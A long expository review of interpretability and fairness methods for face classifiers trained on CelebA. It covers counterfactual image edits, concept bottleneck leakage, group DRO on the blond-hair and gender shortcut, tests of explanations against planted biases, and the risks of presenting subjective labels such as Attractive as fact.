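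Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Which Style Makes Me Attractive?*, reduce the need for naming by deciding in advance what each edit may change. They use one network that outlines the parts of a face and another that locates points along its features. Suppose J lists how fast each measured quantity, such as the colour of each pixel in the mouth region, responds to each number in the generator's code. A small step of size α in direction n then changes those quantities by about

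α² nᵀJᵀJn

where the change is the sum of squared differences. Li and colleagues look for directions in which this value is large for the mouth and close to zero for the rest of the picture. They then use the attractiveness classifier's gradient to choose, among the permitted directions, the one that raises its score.

A direction that changed the outline of the face also opened the mouth. After Li and colleagues added a restriction to prevent that, the direction still changed the colour of the face until they added another. The method needs no attribute labels, but it can only identify changes that the face-analysis networks can measure. Soft light on the cheeks would probably appear as a change of skin colour.

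### Letting users name attributes

Users can also type the attributes they want to test. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* introduces a method for this called ZOOM, which uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, which are similar when a picture matches a description. To test eyeglasses, ZOOM subtracts CLIP's numbers for "a face" from those for a face with eyeglasses and finds the style coordinates of a face generator that change pictures in the corresponding way. It then searches for the edit strength that most changes the classifier's output, with penalties for altering the overall picture or the trait the classifier is meant to detect.

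The researchers applied ZOOM to classifiers trained on CelebA. Shorter hair or a less joyful expression made the age classifier more likely to return "old", and the eyeglasses classifier was sensitive to bushy eyebrows. Neither joy nor hair length is a CelebA label. The results also depended on which attribute words the researchers gave ZOOM. With the initial list, it flipped 62.0% of the age classifier's predictions. This rose to 72.1% after they added "beard", 87.5% after "smiling" and 91.0% after "lipstick".

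Text models introduce their own biases. CLIP learned the meanings of words from captioned pictures. If captions mention lipstick mostly for women, the edit for "lipstick" may make the whole face more feminine, as a concept direction learned from CelebA might. The paper presumes CLIP "to be free of bias" but does not show that it is. The researchers also used CLIP to check whether each edit changed only the intended attribute, so a mistaken association could affect both the edit and the check. Training an editor and its oracle on CelebA labels creates the same circularity.

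Some evidence counts against the worst problems. The sensitivity results were similar for different wordings, such as "a picture of a person" and "a portrait of a person". In a user study, two groups agreed in 94.1% and 90.8% of cases that the edited face kept the same value for the trait under test. This rules out one kind of unwanted change, but lipstick could still be associated with gender when the classifier under test predicts age.

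In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (2025) use one model to describe a picture and a second to turn the description into short tags. Their method, DeX, then subtracts the text representation of up to three tags from the picture's representation and checks whether the classifier's decision changes. They tested it on a classifier that predicts whether photographs are private, not on faces.

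DeX doesn't generate an edited picture, which saves compute but leaves viewers with nothing to inspect. It also requires a classifier that works from a shared representation of text and pictures, so it can't directly explain a CelebA network that works from pixels. Subtracting one term can also weaken related ones. Removing "baby" from one picture also reduced its similarity to "one year old". That is reasonable for two related terms, but subtracting lipstick could remove femininity in the same way.

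Baia and Cavallaro also describe DiffEx, which uses a vision-language model to propose attributes and a diffusion model to make the edits. Because the attributes are proposed automatically, the user does not have to suspect in advance that lighting matters. But a model trained on captions may produce a description such as "a smiling woman with red lipstick" that omits the lighting.

### Models that must decide through attributes

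Concept bottleneck models build labelled attributes into the classifier itself. The first part of the classifier scores the attributes, and the second part predicts the target using only those scores.

A user can correct an attribute. If the model gives eyeglasses a score of 0.1 for a photo of a woman wearing glasses, the user can set the score to 1 and see whether the classification changes.

Developers can train the two parts separately, so that the second part learns from the true attribute labels, or jointly, with one penalty for wrong attributes and another for wrong final predictions. In joint training, the attribute scores can shift to improve the final predictions.

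Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, used CelebA to study what happens when a model has too few attributes for its task. Their model was given six attributes for sorting faces into 256 classes. Six yes-or-no attributes have only 64 combinations, so a model that used nothing else could predict at most 64 of the classes.

Their solution was to give each attribute two lists of numbers, one for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻), and combine them according to the attribute's probability p:

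c = p · c⁺ + (1 − p) · c⁻

Correcting the attribute sets p to 1 or 0. But both lists are computed from the picture, so they can contain information about much more than the attribute.

#### Leakage

Leakage occurs when attribute scores carry information that the attributes do not. Suppose a bottleneck model can use only the Smiling attribute to predict the target, Attractive, which depends on studio lighting. Joint training could teach the model to give smiling faces a score of 0.97 under studio lighting and 0.90 elsewhere. A user would read both scores as "smiling", but the second part of the model could use the difference to detect the lighting. The displayed explanation, "attractive because smiling", would then be false.

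Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two forms. With I(A; B) as the amount that knowing A tells us about B, a score ĉᵢ for attribute cᵢ has task leakage if

I(ĉᵢ; target) > I(cᵢ; target)

and inter-concept leakage if it reveals more about another attribute than the true value of cᵢ does. The smile score above has task leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces leakage to attributes that do not fully determine the target, which is the usual situation in practice.

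*ELUDE* found strong signs of leakage in a jointly trained bottleneck model for 200 bird species. The true values of the model's 112 attributes reproduced only 29.4% of its outputs, barely more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. Some of the shortfall must come from errors in predicting the attributes. But the model's developers had found that its accuracy fell significantly when they rounded the predicted scores towards yes or no, so the exact scores evidently mattered.

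A model can have a low leakage score even when its attributes explain its decisions poorly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and only 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM scored so low because it predicts the target from the picture rather than from its attributes.

#### Whether to prevent it

Allowing only yes-or-no attribute values prevents this leakage, but it can greatly reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga reduced the bird vocabulary from 112 attributes to 22. A bottleneck model with little leakage then identified 47.6% of birds correctly, while one with 500 additional unlabelled activations reached 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage can be benign if the extra information stays separate from the attributes and the model still responds to corrections. To encourage this, training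 also penalizes wrong predictions made after every attribute has been set to its true value.

With this penalty, the two models relied on similar attributes. On average, they shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, compared with 2.0 without the penalty. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the usual measures give no reason to call the more accurate model less interpretable.

That conclusion is persuasive for someone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections, but less so for someone who wants a faithful explanation. A model without leakage may misidentify more birds, but its attributes fully account for every prediction, including the wrong ones. In a model with 500 unlabelled activations, the attributes may account for only part of a prediction, and the overlap of the largest weights doesn't show how large that part is.

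Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, directly measure how much a model relies on unlabelled information. They replace that information with values that do not depend on the picture and count how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy often relied heavily on the unlabelled information, and a penalty on changed predictions reduced this reliance. This measure does not cover leakage within the attribute scores, which would have to be prevented separately.

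In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) instead let corrections affect the unlabelled part. Their model learns which unlabelled values tend to accompany each attribute and updates those values when a user corrects the attribute. In tests on images of birds and other animals, it improved accuracy with incomplete vocabularies and still responded well to corrections. In a face classifier, though, correcting "heavy makeup" to "no makeup" might also change the unlabelled values that represent studio lighting. The classification could then change because of the lighting, and the user would wrongly attribute the change to the makeup.

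### Fixed and open lists

A fixed list of forty attributes lets auditors compare results across different classifiers, and lets researchers automatically count how many attributes an edit has changed. But CelebA has no label for lighting, so an edit that altered only the lighting would count as changing nothing, which is the best possible score on that measure.

An open-ended list of attributes can include lighting, but someone has to recognise and name it. One viewer might write "bright", another might write "professional photo", and a text model might output "glamorous", which also suggests makeup. Anyone comparing two classifiers then has to decide whether different names refer to the same attribute.

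It makes sense to start with the forty labels and report how often they reproduce the classifier's outputs. Even if they reproduce nearly all of them, a search without labels is worthwhile, because attributes such as makeup can stand in for something the labels omit. Several people should independently name each change the search finds, as in the StylEx study. If they suggest lighting, a photographer can test this by photographing the same people, with the same makeup and expression, in studio light and by a window.

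## Spurious attributes and tests of explanations against known answers

Suppose that, according to an explanation, a gender classifier relies on blond hair. Hair colour does not define gender, so either the classifier or the explanation is at fault, but the explanation alone is not enough to tell which. The classifier may use hair colour as a shortcut, an attribute that correlated with the target in the training data but does not define it. The explanation is then faithful, and the developers should retrain the classifier. Or the classifier may not use hair colour, and the explanation may reflect a correlation in the pictures used to compute it, in which case retraining would not help.

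In the blond-hair experiments of Goyal and colleagues, described earlier, the gender classifier relied on hair colour when nearly all the women and almost none of the men in the training pictures were blond, and editing the hair colour changed its output substantially. When the split was 60% and 40%, the edit had little effect, yet TCAV still gave blond hair a high score. Comparing the average outputs for unedited blond and non-blond faces also exaggerated the effect in this second case, giving a difference of 0.152, about three times the change produced by editing.

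### Blond hair and gender

CelebA's best-known shortcut reverses these roles, with hair colour as the target and gender as the shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided the 162,770 training pictures into four groups by gender and by blond or darker hair. Only 1,387 pictures, or 0.9%, show blond men. A network could misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy. The researchers therefore also reported worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

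An ordinary network classified 94.8% of new pictures correctly on average, but only 41.1% in its worst group, blond men. It classified at least 99.9% of the training pictures correctly in every group, so it seems to have memorised the blond men it was trained on without learning to recognise new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues tried to correct this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Ordinary training reduces the average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions, over all pictures. Group DRO instead reduces

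max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The algorithm gives each group a weight that scales its training steps, and raises the weight of groups with a high loss. At first the weighting made no difference, because a network that fits every training picture has almost no loss in any group. It worked once the researchers stopped training early or penalised large network weights.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
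|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard settings | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, tuned settings | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling of the four groups, tuned settings | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO, tuned settings | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Drawing pictures from the four groups equally often achieved most of the improvement. The standard deviations published with the tuned results imply that the worst group has only about 180 test pictures, so a difference of two or three points between methods could be due to chance.

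Researchers still use this benchmark but have added harder conditions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also changes the composition of the smallest group between training and testing. One competing method had slightly higher worst-group accuracy on the original data, but its performance fell by about 34.7% under this change.

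Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods, including group DRO, on several datasets. They used very little data and an extreme skew that was also present in the validation pictures. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender helped to develop, gave the most consistent improvement. It uses counterfactual images to repair a classifier:

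1. Edit each training picture until the classifier changes its decision.
2. Ask a teacher, either a person or an unbiased second classifier, whether the target really changed.
3. If it did not, add the edited picture to the training data with its original label.
4. Train the classifier again, and repeat if necessary.

In one example, an edit was supposed to add a smile but only made a watermark more visible. Adding that picture to the training data as "not smiling" weakens the link between watermarks and smiles. Unlike Group DRO, CFKD does not require a group label for each picture. Delzer and Bender also found that when the validation data contain very few minority pictures, researchers cannot reliably choose a method's settings. High worst-group accuracy is therefore achievable on CelebA, where every picture has a gender label, but harder to reach where group labels are missing and minority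 pictures are scarce.

Low accuracy on blond men does not by itself prove that a network uses gender. The accuracy could also be low because blond men are rare in the training data, or because annotators applied the blond label differently to men. Showing that the network uses gender requires changing the person's gender in a picture, as in the CelebA-CF experiments described below.

### A gender classifier that looked at lips

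*FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) combines many heat maps to look for shortcuts. The method divides each face picture into 19 regions, such as the upper lip, hair, eyeglasses and background, and averages the picture's Grad-CAM heat map within each region. It then averages these values over all the test pictures that contain the region, to rank the regions for the classifier as a whole. For each region, it also displays the small patches with the most heat, so that a person can see what they have in common.

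In one test, Sarridis and colleagues selected CelebA pictures so that 99% of the women wore lipstick and 99% of the men did not. They trained a gender classifier on these pictures and applied FaceX to a balanced test set. The lips ranked first, and the researchers describe the classifier as using lipstick as a shortcut.

In twelve tests, six for gender and six for age, the researchers deliberately introduced a skew in an attribute and checked whether the explanation found it. The region with that attribute ranked first in six tests and had an average rank of 2.25, whereas a random ordering of the 19 regions would give an average rank of about 10.

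FaceX looks better when judged by the average than when its results are compared with those for a classifier trained without an added skew. Sarridis and colleagues also trained such a classifier, for gender, on CelebA. The table compares the ranks of the four attributes that appear in both experiments.

| Attribute | Rank of its region with a planted skew | Rank of its region without one |
|---|---|---|
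| Blond Hair | 3 | 18 |
| Wearing Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
| Wearing Necklace | 2 | 3 |
| Wearing Earrings | 5 | 6 |

Only hair clearly rose in rank. The lips ranked first for both classifiers, so their rank in the planted test is weak evidence that FaceX detected the added skew. The ordinary classifier may have used lipstick too, since Wearing Lipstick and Male are strongly correlated in CelebA. But a region's rank cannot show whether a classifier used lipstick or the shape of the lips. Lucieri and colleagues noted the same ambiguity in their maps.

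A gender classifier trained on FairFace, a set of 108,000 faces balanced by gender and race, gives a more useful comparison. The lips ranked only 13th for that classifier. Training on CelebA seems to have made its classifier rely on the mouth much more than the task requires, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

### Checking that the classifier learned the planted answer

Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on skewed data may not use the skewed attribute. When they planted earrings in the gender data, the network focused on the lips, perhaps because lipstick was easier to learn and was common among the women with earrings. When they planted two attributes at once, the region of the better-ranked attribute had an average rank of 1.25, and the region of the other had an average rank of 6.67. If a network uses only one of the two, a low FaceX rank for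 the other is correct, but it would count as a failure in this test.

A better test therefore first measures how much the classifier uses the planted attribute, then scores the explanation. Goyal and colleagues did this with photographs of bathrooms and showers, into which they pasted the same object at a fixed position. They chose two scenes that are easy to confuse because they had found that networks otherwise tended to ignore the object. They could produce each picture with and without the object, so they knew its true effect on the classifier's output.

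They compared this effect with four estimates. For "generated pairs", a generative model produced pictures from random codes, both with and without the object. For "edited photographs", the model encoded a real picture first. The "plain difference" is the difference between the average outputs for unedited pictures with and without the object.

| Bathrooms and showers with the object | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited photographs | Plain difference | TCAV |
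|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The plain difference was always too large because it includes the effect of everything else that differs between the scenes. Editing real photographs showed only about half the effect in the two most skewed cases, so an auditor using that method would detect the shortcut but underestimate its effect. The TCAV scores are on a different scale, but they were close to the maximum even when the true effect was 0.33.

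Generated pairs were the most accurate overall, but the task was easy for a generative model because the object always had the same size and position. Lipstick, by contrast, varies in colour, and lips vary in shape and position. Alipour and colleagues' check with known attribute weights has a similar limitation.

### Tests for counterfactual images

Researchers have tested counterfactual methods by making smiling and gender perfectly correlated in a classifier's training data, for example by using only pictures of smiling men and unsmiling women. They then edit faces to change the classifier's decision and use an oracle to check whether both attributes changed. A good method should change both, because the classifier could have learned either.

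Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), who introduced DiME in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, object that this test is too extreme. It links only two attributes, and completely, whereas many of CelebA's attributes are partly correlated. It also assumes that an oracle trained on ordinary CelebA data can tell the attributes apart.

Their second objection is to counting how many attributes an edit changes, where lower is usually considered better. Suppose a smile classifier also relies on several irrelevant attributes. A method that reveals all of them will change many attributes, so it will score worse than a method that changes only the mouth, even though the latter hides the classifier's faults.

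They propose the correlation difference instead:

CD = Σ |c(a) − ĉ(a)|

The sum runs over the attributes a. The first term, c(a), is the correlation between attribute a and the target in the dataset's labels. The oracle examines each face before and after the edit and records −1 if an attribute disappeared, 1 if it appeared and 0 if it stayed the same. Then ĉ(a) is the correlation between the changes in attribute a and the changes in the target.

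For smiles, DiME scored 2.30 and an earlier method, DiVE, scored 2.36, where lower is better. DiME's advantage looked much larger when measured by the number of attributes changed, at 3.72 against 4.63. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that this count gave a misleading impression of DiME's superiority. Guo and colleagues still reported both measures in 2026.

The correlation difference is also flawed because it compares the edits with correlations in the labels instead of with what the classifier uses. It therefore gives better scores to explanations that reproduce correlations in the data, even when the classifier has not learned them. If a lipstick classifier responds only to lipstick, faithful edits would change the lipstick and leave gender alone, so ĉ for Male would be 0. The label correlation is −0.789, so the faithful method would receive a penalty of 0.789. A method that made every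 face more feminine whenever it added lipstick could avoid this penalty entirely.

### Feeding one classifier's edits to others

An auditor may want to know which attributes changed in an edited picture without inspecting thousands of faces. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, pass each edited picture to other attribute classifiers. Their method encodes a face with a generative model and shifts the code in the direction that lowers the output of the classifier under study. It stops when the output has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise. A second classifier then scores the face before and after the edit:

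relative change = change in the second classifier's output / change in the first classifier's output

If an edit lowers a smile classifier's output from 0.9 to 0.3 and an open-mouth classifier's output from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is −0.3/−0.6, or 0.5. A value near 1 means the two outputs change by about the same amount, 0 means the open-mouth output does not change, and a negative value means they move in opposite directions.

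Cohen and colleagues compared the average relative changes with the correlations in CelebA's labels. Male and Big Nose are strongly correlated in the labels and in the classifiers' predictions, but the relative change was low. Pointy Nose and Smiling had a weak correlation but a high relative change, so label correlations alone would not have revealed the connection between their classifiers. That connection may not concern the shape of a nose, because the Pointy Nose label is so unreliable.

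They also planted a known answer in the classifier itself:

biased smile score = smile score + 0.3 × arched-eyebrow score

For one face, the relative change of the arched-eyebrow classifier rose from 0.01 with the ordinary smile classifier to 0.97 with the biased one, and the eyebrows visibly changed. The biased classifier certainly uses the planted attribute, but the test is easy because the classifier that detected the change was also added to the smile score. The edit was designed to lower that combined score, so it would tend to lower the eyebrow score even if the eyebrows barely changed.

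Cohen and colleagues then used the method to examine attempts to remove the gender shortcut from blond-hair classifiers. They also measured the classifiers' area under the curve (AUC) on blond men and non-blond women, the faces that a gender shortcut would most often misclassify. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random blond face above a random non-blond one.

| Blond-hair classifier | Relative change of the Male classifier | AUC |
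|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.052 | 0.91 |
| Group DRO | 0.025 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary training, separate experiment | −0.081 | 0.77 |
| FLAC, a different correction method | −0.039 | 0.93 |

Both corrections brought the relative change closer to 0 and improved the AUC. Even before correction, however, lowering the blond-hair output by 0.6 raised the Male output by only about 0.03 to 0.05. This suggests that the edits mainly changed the hair, and that they may reveal little of a shortcut when changing the target attribute lowers the output more easily.

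### Synthetic faces rated by people

People can also judge which attributes an edit has changed, in place of an oracle. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues combined generated faces with human ratings to study errors in gender classification. They started with the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portrait photographs on which commercial gender classifiers had made far more errors for dark-skinned women than for other groups. They trained one classifier on CelebA and another on FairFace, and both showed the same pattern.

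The light-skinned and dark-skinned women in the benchmark differed in hair length as well as skin colour. Almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. If the classifiers tend to misclassify short-haired women as men, dark-skinned women will have a higher error rate even if skin colour plays no part.

To separate the two, the researchers produced what they call transects, which are grids of faces that vary in chosen attributes while the others stay roughly constant. The procedure was as follows:

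1. Generate faces with StyleGAN2 and have people rate their attributes.
2. Find the direction in the generator's code that corresponds to each attribute, and adjust the directions so that moving along one changes the other attributes as little as possible.
3. Produce 1,000 grids of eight faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
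4. Have people rate every face for gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and realism.
5. Compare the classifiers' answers with the gender that people perceived, not the one the generator was supposed to produce.

After excluding unsuitable faces and everyone who looked younger than an adult, the researchers had 5,335 pictures. The classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair, but changing the skin colour had no consistent effect. To allow for differences that remained within the grids, Balakrishnan and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts errors from all the rated attributes:

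log-odds of an error = β₀ + Σ βⱼxⱼ

Each xⱼ is 1 if the face has attribute j and 0 otherwise, and βⱼ is the estimated effect of that attribute with the others held constant. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. Developers relying on the ordinary photographs would have added more pictures of dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the results from the synthetic faces suggested adding more short-haired women and long-haired men of all races.

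Despite this result, the two classifiers did fail more often on the dark-skinned women in that benchmark's original photographs. The result also does not extend to the commercial systems, which the researchers did not test on the synthetic faces.

The generator also made unintended changes. Lengthening a man's hair often added a beard, which may explain why long hair did not increase the errors for men. Changing dark-skinned faces from male to female tended to add earrings, which could have helped a classifier recognise these faces as women and so hidden an effect of skin colour. The formula could adjust for the beards because people had rated facial hair, but it could not adjust for the earrings, which nobody had rated. The formula also assumes that each attribute has a separate, additive effect, which Balakrishnan and colleagues say is untrue.

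### Why stable answers do not guarantee equal treatment

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, first presented in 2024, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead edited real CelebA photographs, using an image editor that follows text instructions to change sex-related features such as the jawline, facial hair and Adam's apple. The resulting dataset, CelebA-CF, began with 720 pairs of original and edited pictures. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept only the 230 that at least three accepted.

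Five other people then checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, the apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of the pairs, and blond hair, gray hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% on average. The editor tended to remove makeup when it made women look male, so the researchers allowed changes in makeup. Some changes in a classifier's output may therefore be caused by the change in makeup.

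Jung and colleagues used the pairs to test blond-hair classifiers. They counted how often the sex edit flipped a classifier's decision. They also used the full CelebA test set to measure the largest difference between women and men in how often the classifier gives a given answer to pictures with the same hair label. If it recognised 90% of blond women and 45% of blond men, for example, this gap would be at least 45 percentage points. In a further test, they used a second editor to change people's hair length.

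| Training method | Accuracy | Decisions flipped by the sex edit | Decisions flipped by the hair-length edit | Gap between the sexes, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD) | 93.1% | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 |

Counterfactual pairing trains a network to produce similar activations for a picture and its sex-edited version. After this training, the network's decisions flipped much less often when the sex was edited, but the gap between the sexes grew. The edits changed facial features but not hair length, so the network could still treat long-haired and short-haired people differently. This affects women and men unequally because hair length is correlated with sex.

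Jung and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If changing someone's sex never affects a classifier's answers, the gap between the sexes can be no larger than the effect of the correlated attribute, here hair length. Such a classifier may or may not have a large gap if it responds strongly to hair length, but it has no gap if it ignores hair length, provided that the simple causal model behind the proof is correct.

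CKD, a different method from CFKD, trains a new network to imitate the average activations that an ordinary network produces for the two pictures in a pair. The ordinary network responds less to hair length than the one trained by counterfactual pairing, and the new network learns this weaker response. The gap fell to 13.2 points, and accuracy fell by about 2.5 points.

The hair-length column may be the most informative for explaining the ordinary classifier. It suggests that CelebA's well-known gender shortcut is partly a hair-length shortcut, and an explanation limited to CelebA's labels could not include hair length. The comparison is rough because the two edits used different pictures and different editors, and because shortening someone's hair also leaves less blond hair in the picture.

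The 2.5% may also overstate how stable counterfactual pairing is, because Jung and colleagues made the training pairs with the same editor and instructions as the test pairs. The network may partly have learned to ignore how this editor changes faces, and it might react more strongly if a different editor made the same change.

### The circularity argument

That last problem is an example of a wider one. Many tests of explanations use CelebA to train the classifier, the editor and the oracle, so all three may share the same mistakes. For a test of whether a classifier uses lipstick, the argument runs as follows:

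1. Lipstick and female faces go together in CelebA, so the classifier may have learned to respond to lipstick, to femininity or to both.
2. An editor trained on the same pictures and labels may make a face more feminine when it adds lipstick.
3. An oracle trained on the same labels may detect lipstick partly by how feminine a face looks.
4. The test counts as a success if the edit changes the classifier's output and the oracle detects added lipstick.
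5. A classifier that ignores lipstick but responds to femininity could therefore pass the test.

If these premises hold, a success is only weak evidence that the classifier uses lipstick. Suppose an auditor thinks the classifier is equally likely to use lipstick or only femininity. If the test would succeed 90% of the time for a lipstick classifier and 80% of the time for a femininity classifier, a success raises the probability of lipstick from 50% to only about 53% (0.9/(0.9 + 0.8)).

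Evidence supports the premises about editors and oracles. Denton and colleagues' makeup edits sometimes removed beards, and Serianni and colleagues found that lipstick predictions were more closely tied to gender than the lipstick labels were. Cohen and colleagues call the same danger spurious alignment. Their own set-up is especially exposed to it because their 40 attribute classifiers share one network and differ only in the last layer, so a feature that misleads one could easily mislead the others.

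They suggest using several oracles for the same attribute, each trained on a different dataset. This helps if the datasets have different biases. It would help less with lipstick, because women wear it more often than men in most collections of photographs, so every oracle could learn to associate lipstick with women.

Using human raters, as in the work of Balakrishnan and Jung, avoids the third premise. A person can see that an edit that added lipstick also removed a beard. But raters report only what they are asked about, which is why the earrings were not measured, and they may miss faint changes that a classifier detects.

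A more radical reply is to build the editor without the classifier. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) argue that a classifier that steers an edit can pass its biases on to the edit. Their method takes two sets of pictures, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and learns to split each picture's code into a part common to both sets and a part specific to one. It edits a picture by replacing the specific part and keeping the common one. They tested it on images of blood cells, eye scans and brain scans.

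This removes the classifier's influence on the edit but not the influence of the data. Given CelebA faces with and without lipstick, the method would probably treat femininity as part of the difference between the two sets, because the faces with lipstick also tend to look more feminine. The classifier may not use the differences that the edits show, so a researcher would still have to run it on the edited pictures and work out which changes it responded to.

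Some results are hard to explain by shared bias alone. If Cohen and colleagues' edits had only reproduced the correlations in CelebA's labels, Male and Big Nose should have changed together, but they mostly did not. This separation is more convincing because the two classifiers shared almost all of their network.

The argument also applies less to negative results. If an edit adds lipstick and makes a face more feminine, and the classifier's output stays the same, the classifier probably uses neither attribute. This conclusion can be wrong if the edit is too weak to matter or if the two effects cancel each other out. An auditor can check for a weak edit by looking at the pictures, and for cancellation by repeating the test on faces that already look feminine, where adding lipstick should change little else.

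## The harm of explaining a model by labels for beauty, gender and age

An explanation can be faithful to a classifier and still do harm if readers mistake the opinions behind its labels for facts. The main worry is the Attractive label. Unidentified annotators decided which celebrities looked attractive, and a classifier learned to imitate their decisions. An explanation of that classifier lists the traits that drive its predictions, such as heavy makeup or a small nose. Readers may take that list as a fact about what makes a face attractive, when it reflects the taste of a few annotators.

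### From taste to apparent fact

Two people who labelled the same pictures disagreed about Attractive on more than a third of them, which is strong evidence that the label records taste. In *Your face is average. According to that guy* (2017), Yu asked whose definitions labels such as "attractive", "big nose" and "chubby" record.

Yu also examined Betaface, a commercial service that sorted faces into five categories by the distance between the eyes, from "extra close" to "extra far". Yu collected 200 human answers for each of eight faces. The most common answer differed from the service's for four of the faces. More than 75% of people agreed on only one face, and the service gave a different answer for it. The company's chief technology officer told Yu that the service compares each face with its own model of an average face. The service may therefore have measured the distances correctly.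 People disagreed about which distance counts as average, which depends on whose faces are used for comparison. Attractiveness is a bigger problem because the category has no underlying distance to measure.

Such labels can also spread to other datasets. Yu describes a research team that labelled a second face dataset with a predictor trained on CelebA and then treated its predictions as the true values. If a team does this with Attractive, its dataset will reflect the taste of CelebA's annotators even if it contains no CelebA photographs.

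Classifiers match about 82% of CelebA's Attractive labels, whereas the two people in the audit agreed with each other on only 62% of pictures. This suggests that the networks have learned habits particular to whoever labelled CelebA, which other viewers may not share. The comparison is loose, because the pictures differed and the two people may have had unusually different tastes.

It is less certain that an explanation identifies what drives the copy. For young women, Bjøru and colleagues' sufficiency scores ranked removing a big nose first among the changes they compared, while TCAV ranked adding arched eyebrows first. Someone who took these rankings as facts about faces would reach a different conclusion depending on the method.

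The wording matters as well. Bjøru and colleagues write that women most improve their chance of being classified as attractive by removing a big nose, and that "the best strategy for men is to obtain a Pointy Nose". Strictly, both statements are about a classifier, but "strategy" suggests advice, and people repeating the finding can easily drop the phrase "being classified as".

Bjøru and colleagues give a reason not to read their result as advice. They distinguish explanation from algorithmic recourse, which means telling people how they could change a decision about them, and they leave recourse outside their work. Recourse has to be limited to things a person can feasibly change, and it needs a causal model good enough to predict what would happen if they did. The test of Big Nose only changed pictures, using an editor trained on CelebA's labels, so it can't be used to predict how the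 classifier would treat a photograph taken after surgery.

A safer statement would be that, among young women labelled Big Nose whom this classifier had classified as unattractive, it classified 57% as attractive after an image editor removed that attribute from their photos. This wording is clumsier, but readers would not mistake it for beauty advice.

None of these studies tested whether readers actually make the mistake. Bjøru and colleagues warn that people may find an explanation more understandable when it matches what they expected, and so prefer explanations that confirm their existing beliefs. The idea that makeup and a small nose make a woman attractive is a familiar stereotype, so a reader would probably question it less than a finding that the classifier relied on neckties. The last part of the argument is therefore plausible but untested, and it applies more to a newspaper summary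 or a consumer app than to a report written for auditors.

### The case for keeping the labels

Labels are often the only way to show that a model treats people with some trait worse than others. The smile classifier that Denton and colleagues studied was right on 90.0% of the faces not labelled Male and 88.4% of those labelled Male. These accuracies suggest nearly equal treatment, but the kinds of errors it made differed between the two groups.

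| Faces | Smiles missed | Unsmiling faces called smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Male | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Not labelled Male | 5.0% | 16.5% |

The classifier missed men's smiles more than twice as often as women's, and more often labelled women as smiling when they were not. Without CelebA's Male column, no one could have calculated these differences, but the classifier would have behaved the same way. Park and He also needed that column to find that a smile counts towards Attractive for women and against it for men.

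Bjøru and colleagues argue that researchers should not choose the attributes for an explanation according to what ought to guide a classifier, because they could then miss unexpected and unwanted behaviour. An auditor who leaves out Male and Young because the labels are crude may get an explanation that lists cosmetics and hairstyles but doesn't show that the classifier was responding to gender or age.

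Even attractiveness labels can be useful. Suppose a hiring system scores recorded interviews and favours people whom viewers find attractive. An auditor needs viewers' opinions to detect this, so a subjective label is appropriate. The auditor also needs to know whose opinions they are, but CelebA does not include this information. A better dataset would contain ratings from several people, with their individual scores and some information about their backgrounds.

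Random errors in the labels shrink the differences that such an audit measures, as in the earlier goatee example. A measured penalty would therefore still be evidence of a problem, but a small measured difference would be poor evidence that the system was fair.

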